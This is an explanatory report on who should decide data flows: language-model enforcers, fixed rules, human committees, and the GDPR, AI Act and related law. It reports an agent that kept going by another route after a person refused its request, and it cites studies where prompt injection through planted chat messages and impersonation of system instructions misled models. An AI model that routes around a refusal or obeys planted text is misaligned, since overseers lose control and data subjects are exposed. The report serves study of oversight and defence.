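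The version with full logging filled in every audit field and cited only passages it had retrieved. It reached the correct decision in 53.8% of the tasks. In the other 277, it reached the wrong decision but still left auditors a complete record with valid citations. A program that always answered "needs review" would have scored 45.3%, only 8.5 percentage points lower, because that was the correct answer in 272 tasks.

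Mohsenzadegan and colleagues then added a fixed controller that could override the model, and accuracy rose to 61.2%. Of the 401 decisions the controller changed, 181 went from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another. On tasks about conflicting policies, the correct answer was always "needs review" and the controller always gave it. Correct decisions rose by 89 on those tasks and fell by 45 in total on the others, mostly in risk classification, where accuracy dropped from 70.7% to 47.3%. Without the conflict tasks, the version that did not override the model was more accurate by ten percentage points.

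de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*, found a much larger benefit from fixed controls. They work at the AI lab of the bank Santander and gave Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, 300 invented banking cases with five possible answers. With only a written policy, the model was right in 42% of cases. With fixed gates and three other mechanisms outside the model, the system was right in 91%.

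The comparison is biased towards the gates, because the answers counted as correct also came from a rule-based score that used the same risk figures. The gates can't account for the whole gain, since they decided about 98 cases and the number of correct answers rose by about 146. When the researchers removed information from the cases, accuracy fell to 33% without the controls and 39% with them, so fixed rules did little to make up for the missing information.

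Gates help when they check something definite, such as whether an agreement exists or a risk score exceeds a limit. The controller in Policy-as-Skill instead reacted to the wording of whatever policy passages the system had retrieved, for every kind of task. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that designers should choose for each policy whether a fixed rule may override the model. The hospital has good reason to automate denial when an ethics approval is missing, but not when the meaning of "non-commercial" is in doubt.

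### Older and newer models on access rules

Some designs put the data itself in the prompt and rely on the model to withhold it. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) tested seven models on this task, using three sets of 3,500 questions about an invented company of 45,233 employees. Each prompt contained a question, six employees' records and the access rules, which allowed only the employee, their supervisor and the human resources department to see an employee's data.

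The best model, Grok-2, handled 96% of the legitimate questions correctly but 65% of the forbidden ones. Llama 3.3 70B handled 98% of the legitimate questions correctly and 24% of the forbidden ones, because it nearly always gave out the data. When users posed as someone else by imitating the format of the system's instructions, no model was right in more than 51% of cases.

All seven models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the requested action stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes, for instance when a manager withdraws an authorisation, so a model can't pass by treating all refunds or data transfers as suspicious. Three security experts labelled the 200 resulting cases and agreed on 186 before discussion. Qwen3.5-27B,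 a mid-sized open model, got all 160 test cases right when it could reason at length before answering.

The same model was also correct on 99.1% of 1,215 requests taken from public examples for two policy engines. It wrongly allowed one of 448 forbidden requests and wrongly denied ten of 767 permitted ones. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B allowed 261 of the forbidden requests (58%), so an enforcer's reliability can depend heavily on which model it uses.

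One wrong allow in 448 is a good result, but the true rate could be just over 1% at 95% confidence. At that rate, if the hospital received 1,000 forbidden requests a year, the model would wrongly allow about ten. The policies in this part of the test were also written in formal languages, which an ordinary policy engine already handles correctly. The result shows that the model can follow precise rules, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model would interpret a consent form.

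Adding a second model as a check doesn't necessarily help. When Jing and colleagues had GPT-OSS Safeguard review everything that Qwen3.5-27B allowed, it overturned the one wrong decision, but also 171 correct ones.

In the same study, when Qwen3.5-9B had to output the policy requirements, its findings and the evidence along with its decision, software couldn't read the answer in 117 to 124 of 160 cases. The enforcement point blocked each of these requests, so they looked like denials in a simple count. Forcing the output into a fixed format solved this, but the model still made wrong decisions. An audit log should therefore distinguish requests the model decided to deny from requests blocked because it gave no usable answer.

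### Rewording, hidden instructions and model updates

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model may change its answer when only the wording of a request changes. de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González resubmitted their banking cases with the fields in reverse order and the risks in softer language. The decision changed in 33% of cases under the written policy alone, and in 26% with the fixed controls. They ran the model with settings meant to give the same output for the same input, so random variation shouldn't explain the changes.

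Requesters can influence the result by changing how they describe a request. If the hospital denies "a joint study with our commercial partner", the analyst could try "an academic collaboration on tumour biology" and then other descriptions until one succeeds. The analyst needn't be dishonest, since both descriptions may be true. Separate fields for recipient, funder and destination would make this harder than a single free-text box would. The hospital could also have a person review repeated requests for the same table.

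Another weakness is that the model receives the policy and the request as text in the same prompt. A project description, an attached document or a comment in a dataset may contain sentences addressed to the model and meant to change its decision. The model has no fully reliable way to tell these from the organisation's real instructions. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models as office assistants, which is a different job from deciding requests but involves similar exposure to other people's text. Messages planted in a workplace chat misled 16 of the models, in 47 of 57 runs. Accuracy figures from tests with honest requesters don't cover this risk. Groschupp and colleagues, for example, assumed that no app would try to trick the model.

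The supplier may also change the model. Groschupp and colleagues gave three OpenAI models the same instructions and compared their answers with the participants' majority view. GPT-4o agreed with the majority on 80% of the tasks, GPT-4.1 on 86%, and GPT-5, the newest, on 78%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 must have given different answers on at least eight of the 111 tasks. A hospital that updated its model would therefore change some of its decisions, even if its policy stayed the same.

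An update can also make a safeguard ineffective. Groschupp and colleagues measured each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its answer. With GPT-4o, confidence tended to be higher where more people had made the same decision (a correlation of 0.51). With GPT-4.1, the correlation was practically zero. A rule that escalates requests when confidence is low might therefore work reasonably well with GPT-4o but escalate almost arbitrary cases after an update to GPT-4.1. The hospital would have to stay on one model version where the supplier permits it, and repeat its tests before any change.

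### Letting the model draft the rules

A model can also help without making policy decisions. It drafts formal rules from the written policy, people check and approve them, and a deterministic enforcer applies them. Reviewers can then catch errors in a draft before any data moves. The enforcer's decisions also don't depend on how a request is worded or change when the model is later changed.

The checking is essential because drafts often contain mistakes. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had an open model with 26 billion parameters draft rules for simulated customer service agents. Their software found structural defects in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. One policy required agents to authenticate the user before any action. The draft blocked every action until the user was authenticated, including the two lookups that perform the authentication,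 so agents could not have authenticated anyone or taken any other action.

Software can find defects of this kind by comparing the rule with a list of available actions. Other rules are well formed but block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues look for these by running new rules on records of past conversations. They found one rule that would have refused 96% of the relevant calls in successful conversations. The hospital could likewise test new rules against its committee's past decisions, though it would have to allow for the committee's mistakes.

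After the checks, the rules reduced the share of data-changing actions that broke policy from 66% to 3% for the airline and from 31% to 7% for the retailer. Each decision took microseconds and needed no call to a model. Yu and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier system in which a model checks every data-changing action, and that system made the simulations 74% slower on average.

A model's drafts are easier to check when its task is narrower. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model only fills in a small template for each sentence of a policy, and a fixed program turns the templates into formal rules. The output exactly matched the reference annotation for only 30 to 64% of sentences, but it was faithful to the meaning of 95.7% of all 714. Here too, the measure made the system look worse than it was. Still, about 30 sentences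 had the wrong meaning, and any of them could give the wrong person access to data.

Approved rules can also fail, because they cover only what somebody foresaw, and a person who approves a long list of plausible drafts may miss the one that is wrong. If an organisation prefers to let a model decide, it can at least make the policy more precise. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) added examples and counterexamples to the rules for AI agents that write software. All 23 models he tested then caught more of the forbidden actions, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points. The test cases were synthetic, and Beno works for a company that sells approval tools for such agents. The hospital's committee could write similar examples for "non-commercial", such as a joint study whose results the company may publish but not patent.

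The two approaches can work together. In *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026), a model translates requests in everyday language into a structured form, fixed algorithms update the policy, and people approve the result. A few recent models translated more than 95% of the test requests correctly, but many others did poorly. In the hospital, a model could turn the analyst's project description into separate statements about funding, patents and expected products. The analyst would confirm these statements, and fixed rules would then decide the request or send it to the committee.

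## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

When the enforcer sends the analyst's request to the data access committee, the hospital expects the members to contribute something the software lacks, often knowledge. A member may remember that the company patented the results of its last joint study, which isn't recorded in the request. Members can also doubt the stated purpose and question the analyst about it. They may recognise a kind of request that nobody anticipated when writing the policy, such as training a commercial language model on the table. Committee review also lets patients know who is accountable if the decision turns out badly.

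Banks use human reviewers for similar reasons. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes front-desk staff and risk analysts who work alongside automated credit models. It argues that real situations are often too complex for the models alone. It is less clear how often reviewers use their own judgment.

### What committee members say

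Rahimzadeh et al. (2024) held 13 interviews with 17 members of data access committees in 2022. All of them rejected fully automating access decisions. They doubted that software could judge sensitive reuse, which they said requires understanding the ethical, legal and cultural setting in which people gave their data. Some said they ask applicants to clarify a study's purpose or explain why they need a particular dataset. One said that some information in requests doesn't "neatly fit into check boxes". Another sits on a committee with community members, who can raise concerns about a scientifically sound study.

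The interviewees were much more willing to give up routine work, such as spotting missing documents and verifying applicants' identities. One complained that requests take too long because nine directors and professors have to read them, and thought software could do half the work.

These opinions come from people whose own role was in question, and Rahimzadeh et al. didn't measure how often a committee's questions changed a decision. But one of the researchers leads DUOS, so the team had no obvious interest in finding opposition to automation.

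In the related survey of 35 committee members by Lawson and colleagues, 86% named record keeping and auditability as a potential benefit of software. Fewer named consistency (71%) or speed (63%), and 9% saw no benefit. Software can improve a committee's records without making any decisions, so the 86% figure doesn't show support for automated decisions.

In the survey, 63% of respondents' committees often or always go back to the original consent form when they assess a request, which label-matching software doesn't do. For the hospital's table, these committees would read what the patients agreed to as well as the label NCU. The other committees rarely or never check the form, so they have much the same information as the software.

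Committees can also reach different decisions from the same opinions because their voting rules differ. In the survey, 41% required unanimity and another 41% a majority. If four of five members support the analyst's request, it passes under majority rule but fails if the vote must be unanimous. Most members (71%) said this work wasn't part of their job description. Six respondents said their committee received more than 100 requests a month, but only two said theirs reviewed that many. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that some busy committees fall behind.

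### Approving one request after another

More than half of the committees in the survey received fewer than ten requests a month. Someone who supervises an automated data platform or an AI agent may get ten in a few minutes. The likely result is what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people who have clicked "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

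Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the tasks required, such as reading bank transactions or private messages.

One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action, and spent about eight seconds on each. They allowed 40% of the unnecessary actions, including 35% of the requests to read private messages. Not all of these approvals were mistakes, because people may welcome help they didn't ask for. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport, but even excluding that call, the group allowed 32% of the unnecessary actions.

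For another group of 44, a language model allowed eight actions itself and passed the other ten, including all seven unnecessary ones, to the participant. The participants allowed 46% of the unnecessary actions. They had fewer prompts than the first group but were no better at stopping the assistant. The prompts described each action neutrally, and a clear warning might have helped. The accounts were also invented, so the participants had nothing to lose. The result is still a problem for any design that relies on escalation, because people can allow unnecessary actions even when software correctly passes them on for review.

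A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. In 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask me", which postponed the decision. When the prompts came, they allowed 67% of the unnecessary actions. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category didn't see its prompts, so those who did may have been more permissive to begin with. An organisation that writes "ask a person" into its policy wherever it is unsure is also postponing the decision.

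Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment on Claude Code, a tool in which a language model writes and runs software. The researchers replaced one ordinary permission prompt during a session with an obviously dangerous command. Of 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

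The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed as a second check, and had behaved in the same way, they would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943.

Anthropic sells the tool and published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier. The testers worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the testers and the classifier would each have blocked. Figures from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their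 own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the plans that the model proposes before it starts work. They may want something else, but a description of the work is also easier to judge than a single technical command.

Reviewers can miss harmful requests that are poorly described. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of mishaps with AI agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. It attributes 80 of these to users who had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts, and 31 to prompts that told users too little (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any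 instructions. Similarly, a hospital reviewer who sees only "copy table onc_03 to region 7" can't tell what is being shared or with whom. The reviewer could judge the same request if it were written as "Send the records of 12,000 cancer patients to a drug company abroad; consent covers non-commercial research only."

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating a long run of approvals as a reason to let the software decide alone, because repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent kept going by another route. If the hospital's committee refuses the copy, the refusal should therefore cover the data flow itself, so that the same records can't leave as an export or a series of small queries.

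### Deference and selective disagreement

Wrong advice from a machine also misleads experts who have more time. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, at every level of experience. In another experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients, and they chose worse when a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily understood explanation. A language model that decides about data flows can produce such an explanation for every decision, including the wrong ones.

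But people don't simply follow a model's advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. About a third chose without help. The rest had advice from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a model that used both, and the researchers told them which kind they had.

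Participants followed the two models equally often, but not very often. Even when a model's advice clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The advice still had an effect, since participants without a model favoured women and those with the discriminatory model favoured men. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount with or without a model.

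Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants were averse to algorithms rather than too trusting of them. The more important result for someone designing a review is that disagreement with the software isn't necessarily a sign of good review. A committee member who distrusts all drug companies, or who used to work with the analyst, may overturn a correct decision. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they needed better guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

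Employers can make reviewers' power to override automated decisions useless. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers could change a person's category, but they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

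In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't do the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve this justification before the agency adopts the system.

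Green's argument is about governments, but the burden of proof seems right for a hospital too. If the hospital relies on its committee to stop wrong allows, it should check whether the committee does. The committee may well do better than the people in these experiments, because its members can read the consent form, argue with one another and wait for the analyst's answer, while most of the experiments tested individuals who responded to a prompt or a recommendation. But the survey and interviews with committee members recorded opinions, not errors, so they can't show how often committees miss wrong allows. Time and expertise don't guarantee that reviewers will catch them either, since experts in the Governance AI study missed valid warnings.

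### Meta's automated risk reviews

In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its assessments of privacy and other risks in new features. Previously, human assessors had to approve a feature before it reached users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision" that lists risks and requirements. The team itself then verifies that it has met the requirements.

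The US Federal Trade Commission has supervised Meta since a 2012 agreement about users' personal information, and current and former employees told NPR that the agreement makes product privacy reviews mandatory. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it was auditing the automated decisions. But the documents showed that it was considering automation for sensitive areas such as risks to young people.

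Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, objected that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things, such as how fast they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable. She thought a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI, but with human checks.

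Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, later disputed the report in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said that people write down in advance the decisions that don't need nuanced discussion, and software applies them. Issues that the automated review flags or doesn't cover go to a person, he added. Sherman also expected the process to expand to accessibility, intellectual property and copyright.

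Both accounts can be true, since people can write every rule while nobody reviews individual decisions. They differ more on who sends a difficult case to a person. In Sherman's version, the automated review does this. According to the documents seen by NPR, the choice is largely up to product teams, which have a reason to avoid delay. Even in Sherman's version, the software depends on an honest and complete questionnaire. Meta's audits could show how well this works, but neither NPR nor IAPP reports how many automated decisions the audits overturned.

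### When review is real

Real review differs from a formality in that the reviewer has authority, information and time, and the review has a measured effect on decisions. These conditions overlap with those the EDPS takes from research on effective oversight, which also include "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk rather than, say, meet a target. A review can pass the legal tests of human involvement and still catch very little.

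A reviewer with authority can change the decision without suffering for it. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends including the power to override in the reviewer's task description and letting reviewers stop the whole system if they suspect a general fault. At the hospital, this means committee members can refuse the drug company even if the director has just signed a partnership with it.

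Besides the software's recommendation, the committee needs the facts behind the request: the consent form, the recipient, the destination and any earlier refusals. To limit deference to the software, members could decide some requests before they see its recommendation. EDPS similarly advises testing reviewers from time to time without the system's help. For decisions with a high impact on people, it recommends two independent reviewers and a record of how often they disagree.

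The longer each review takes, the fewer requests the software can escalate. If reading the consent form and the project description takes 20 minutes, one person with no other duties could review about 20 requests in a seven-hour day. If the enforcer sends that person 200, most of them won't get a real review. EDPS recommends setting a maximum workload for each shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during it.

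EDPS suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system, but this rate alone doesn't show how many errors they catch. Suppose the hospital's reviewers change 2% of the software's decisions. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, they may be catching every error. If it is wrong in 20%, they are catching at most one error in ten. A high override rate isn't reassuring either, because EDPS considers a system that needs frequent intervention unfit for use.

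The hospital can resolve the ambiguity by planting requests whose correct answer it already knows. EDPS also recommends this, as long as the exercise doesn't harm anyone or disrupt the reviewers' work. The hospital could add 50 invented requests that the policy clearly forbids, each with a recommendation to allow it, and block any transfer that the reviewers approve. If the reviewers stop 45 of them, their detection rate for such requests is probably between 78% and 97%. If they stop seven, they are doing about as well as the testers of Claude Code. The hospital should also plant permitted requests with a recommendation to deny, because a reviewer who refuses everything would get a perfect score on the forbidden ones.

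## What the law requires when no person reviews a decision

Few laws require a person to examine each data flow. Most data protection rules concern whether the flow is lawful, and a reviewer's approval can't change that. If the hospital's patients didn't consent to the drug company's study and no other legal ground applies, copying their data for it is unlawful, whether software or a committee allowed it. Fewer rules concern who or what makes the decision. The best known is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018.

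### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 prohibits, in principle, decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The EU's Court of Justice held this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, December 2023). Some lawyers had argued that people had to invoke the article, because its text describes a right not to be subject to such decisions.

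A decision can be "solely" automated even if a person saw it. Under 2018 guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, a person's involvement counts only if they have the authority and competence to change the decision and they consider the relevant data. Routinely passing on the software's result doesn't count.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. The GDPR's recitals (explanatory passages that accompany the articles) give recruitment without human intervention and automatic refusal of online credit as examples of similarly significant effects. The guidelines add decisions that affect access to health services.

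An organisation may make such a decision under three exceptions: if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data or other sensitive data also require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, in addition to safeguards.

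*SCHUFA* also widened the meaning of "decision". A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank decided. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the Court ruled otherwise, the applicant could not have found out how the score was calculated, because the bank didn't know and the agency would have had no duty to explain.

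### Three data flows under Article 22

Suppose software copies the hospital's appointment list to its billing system every night. Article 22 doesn't apply, even though nobody reviews the copy, because copying the list doesn't change any patient's rights or treatment. The hospital still needs a legal ground for using the data, and it must secure the copy and limit it to what billing requires.

In the second flow, a phone company's enforcer releases a customer's payment history to a credit agency, the agency calculates a score, and a bank relies on it to refuse a loan. After *SCHUFA*, the agency's score falls under Article 22, and so does the bank's refusal if no one there reviews it. Whether the phone company's release is also a "decision" is unsettled. The Court's broad reading and its concern about gaps in protection favour including it, but the release doesn't evaluate the customer, and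 the same history might help another applicant get a loan. The argument against including it seems the stronger one for raw payment data, but it is much weaker if the phone company sends a warning such as "do not extend credit", which a lender may follow without further assessment.

Blocking a flow can also break the law. When a customer has an error corrected, Article 19 requires the phone company to report the correction to each recipient of the old data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An enforcer that stops the correction from reaching the agency may therefore put the company in breach, even if the block isn't a decision under Article 22.

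In the third flow, a patient requests her own records through the hospital's website and the enforcer refuses. The GDPR entitles her to a copy. In *FT v DW* (C-307/22, 2023), the Court held that patients can get a first copy of their medical records for free and without giving a reason. Since the refusal withholds something the law grants her, it very probably has a legal effect, although the Court has not ruled on this.

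None of the exceptions fits this refusal well. It isn't necessary for a contract, and few patients will have explicitly consented to automatic refusals. Unless national law authorises the automatic refusal, a person should make the decision. If the software refused because of her diagnosis, such as when a label restricts psychiatric notes, the stricter rule on sensitive data also applies. The hospital may ask for more proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts, and software can send that request. If the hospital refuses, it must give her the reasons within a month and tell her that she can complain. The hospital could release records automatically and send every proposed refusal to a member of staff.

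### Records the GDPR requires indirectly

The GDPR doesn't explicitly require a log entry for each policy decision. Article 30 requires a register of processing activities, which describes categories of data and recipients rather than individual flows. However, the hospital must be able to demonstrate that it complies, and three rulings show how difficult that would be without more detailed records.

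In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the person how different data would have changed the outcome may help. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then balances the interests.

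The ruling concerns decisions under Article 22, so it wouldn't cover the nightly billing copy. For decisions it does cover, an organisation needs to know which data and rules produced the person's result. An organisation that has since changed its model and kept only the current version may be unable to explain a disputed decision.

Two other rulings apply to data flows whether or not software decided them. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21, 2023), the Court held that an organisation must tell people who ask exactly who received their data, unless it cannot identify the recipients or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The hospital therefore could not answer only "research partners" if it could name the drug company. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), a Finnish bank customer wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court held that he could learn when and why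 his data was consulted, but not the names of the employees who consulted it on the bank's instructions, unless he needed those names to exercise his rights.

A wrongly allowed data flow may also be a personal data breach. The hospital must document every breach, its effects and the measures taken. It must normally notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Both duties are difficult to meet if the enforcer keeps no record of what it allowed.

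### What became of the changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, a decision with significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the three exceptions applied. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions were almost the same, so the rewording might have mattered less than a change to the contract exception. An automated decision could now count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether" a person could have made it. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation isn't necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists, so a bank that could employ loan officers has more difficulty justifying automated loan decisions.

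The member states restored the prohibition but kept much of the contract change. An April explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the structure of Article 22 and moves the clarification about contracts into a recital. Under the recital in the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), organisations should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. By then the Council's presidency no longer presented Article 22 as a simplification, and it is not among the 17 measures listed in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

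None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not adopted one, which it must do before negotiations can begin. On 19 November a coalition was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification, in LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). The original Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026, and a company can't rely on the draft recital.

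Two other changes in the package would matter to the hospital. The Commission's definition of scientific research expressly allowed research that also furthers a commercial interest. The Council's April note lists autonomy and independence among the criteria, which could exclude a study whose sponsor controls the results. Under either version, if the hospital relies on consent to non-commercial research, it would still have to establish what the patients agreed to. The June draft would require notification only of data breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would extend the deadline to 96 hours. The hospital would still have to document every breach.

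### When an enforcer is a high-risk AI system

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use and defines them as systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. Its recitals exclude software that only executes rules written by people, so a label-matching algorithm is probably not an AI system. An enforcer that uses a language model is one, and a mostly rule-based enforcer that scores documents with a trained model may be one too.

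Most AI enforcers still wouldn't be high-risk. The Act reserves that category for safety-related uses in certain regulated products and for a list of uses in areas such as employment, credit and migration. Controlling data flows isn't on the list. A language model that decides whether the analyst may copy the table would normally fall outside the category, even though the records are sensitive. A model that wrongly withholds a record from a clinic before surgery would most likely fall outside it too, unless the software is part of a medical device that meets the conditions for a high-risk product.

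An enforcer can be high-risk if it also judges people for one of the listed purposes. Examples are a model that assesses a borrower's creditworthiness before releasing a file, or one that decides for a public authority whether someone is eligible for healthcare. An enforcer that monitors employees' behaviour and gives each of them a risk score before granting access to data could also be high-risk, because the list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' behaviour. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

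The list also includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. An organisation that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider, the party that develops a system or places it on the market. A hospital that writes its own prompt for such a use could therefore have far more obligations than it expects.

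Four articles deal with logs and oversight of high-risk systems:

- Article 12 requires systems to be able to record events automatically. The records must help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. The Act gives a list of minimum fields only for certain biometric systems, so it doesn't specify what a decision record should contain.
- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to interpret the output, disregard or override it and stop the system. This doesn't mean that somebody has to approve every decision.
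- Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.
- Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties don't apply yet. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a separate Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. A bank that uses AI to assess loan applicants must already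 comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, but not yet with the AI Act's logging rules.

### Looser rules in the UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". For most data, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions. They need an ordinary legal ground, and they must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. They can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a listed set of purposes such as preventing crime, as the ground for these decisions.

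The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data. If a significant decision is based even partly on health data, the organisation needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or legal authority. A British lender has more freedom than a German one to refuse credit automatically, but a British hospital has gained very little freedom to refuse a patient her records automatically because of her diagnosis.

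California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using it must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare services. Human involvement takes a system outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

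In California, covered businesses must give notice before they use automated decision-making technology, explain its logic and the outcome on request, and generally let people opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a reviewer who can overturn the decision. Nor does it have to offer one merely because software moved data between two of its databases, since this isn't a decision to provide or deny one of the services listed in the rules.

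The Californian law applies mainly to larger for-profit businesses and exempts medical information that health privacy laws already cover, so it may well not cover the hospital's table. Even for a covered business, it is unclear whether releasing data to a lender counts as part of the lending decision, and the same uncertainty exists under Article 22.

### A US rule about the flows themselves

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts transactions that let "countries of concern", such as China and Russia, or people and companies connected to them, access large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule applies in the same way whether a person or software allowed the data flow. It took effect in April 2025, and its audit and due diligence requirements followed that October.

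Suppose the hospital is in the United States. The threshold for health data is 10,000 people within 12 months, so a table of 12,000 patients exceeds it. For human genomic data the threshold is only 100. Removing the names doesn't help, because the rule also covers anonymised, pseudonymised and encrypted data. What happens next depends on the recipient and the transaction:

- If a Chinese-owned drug company buys access to the table, the rule forbids the transaction as data brokerage.
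- If an American drug company stores the table with a cloud provider from a country of concern, the contract is a restricted transaction. The parties may proceed only if they meet federal security requirements. If the table contains genomic data above the threshold, the rule forbids this contract too.
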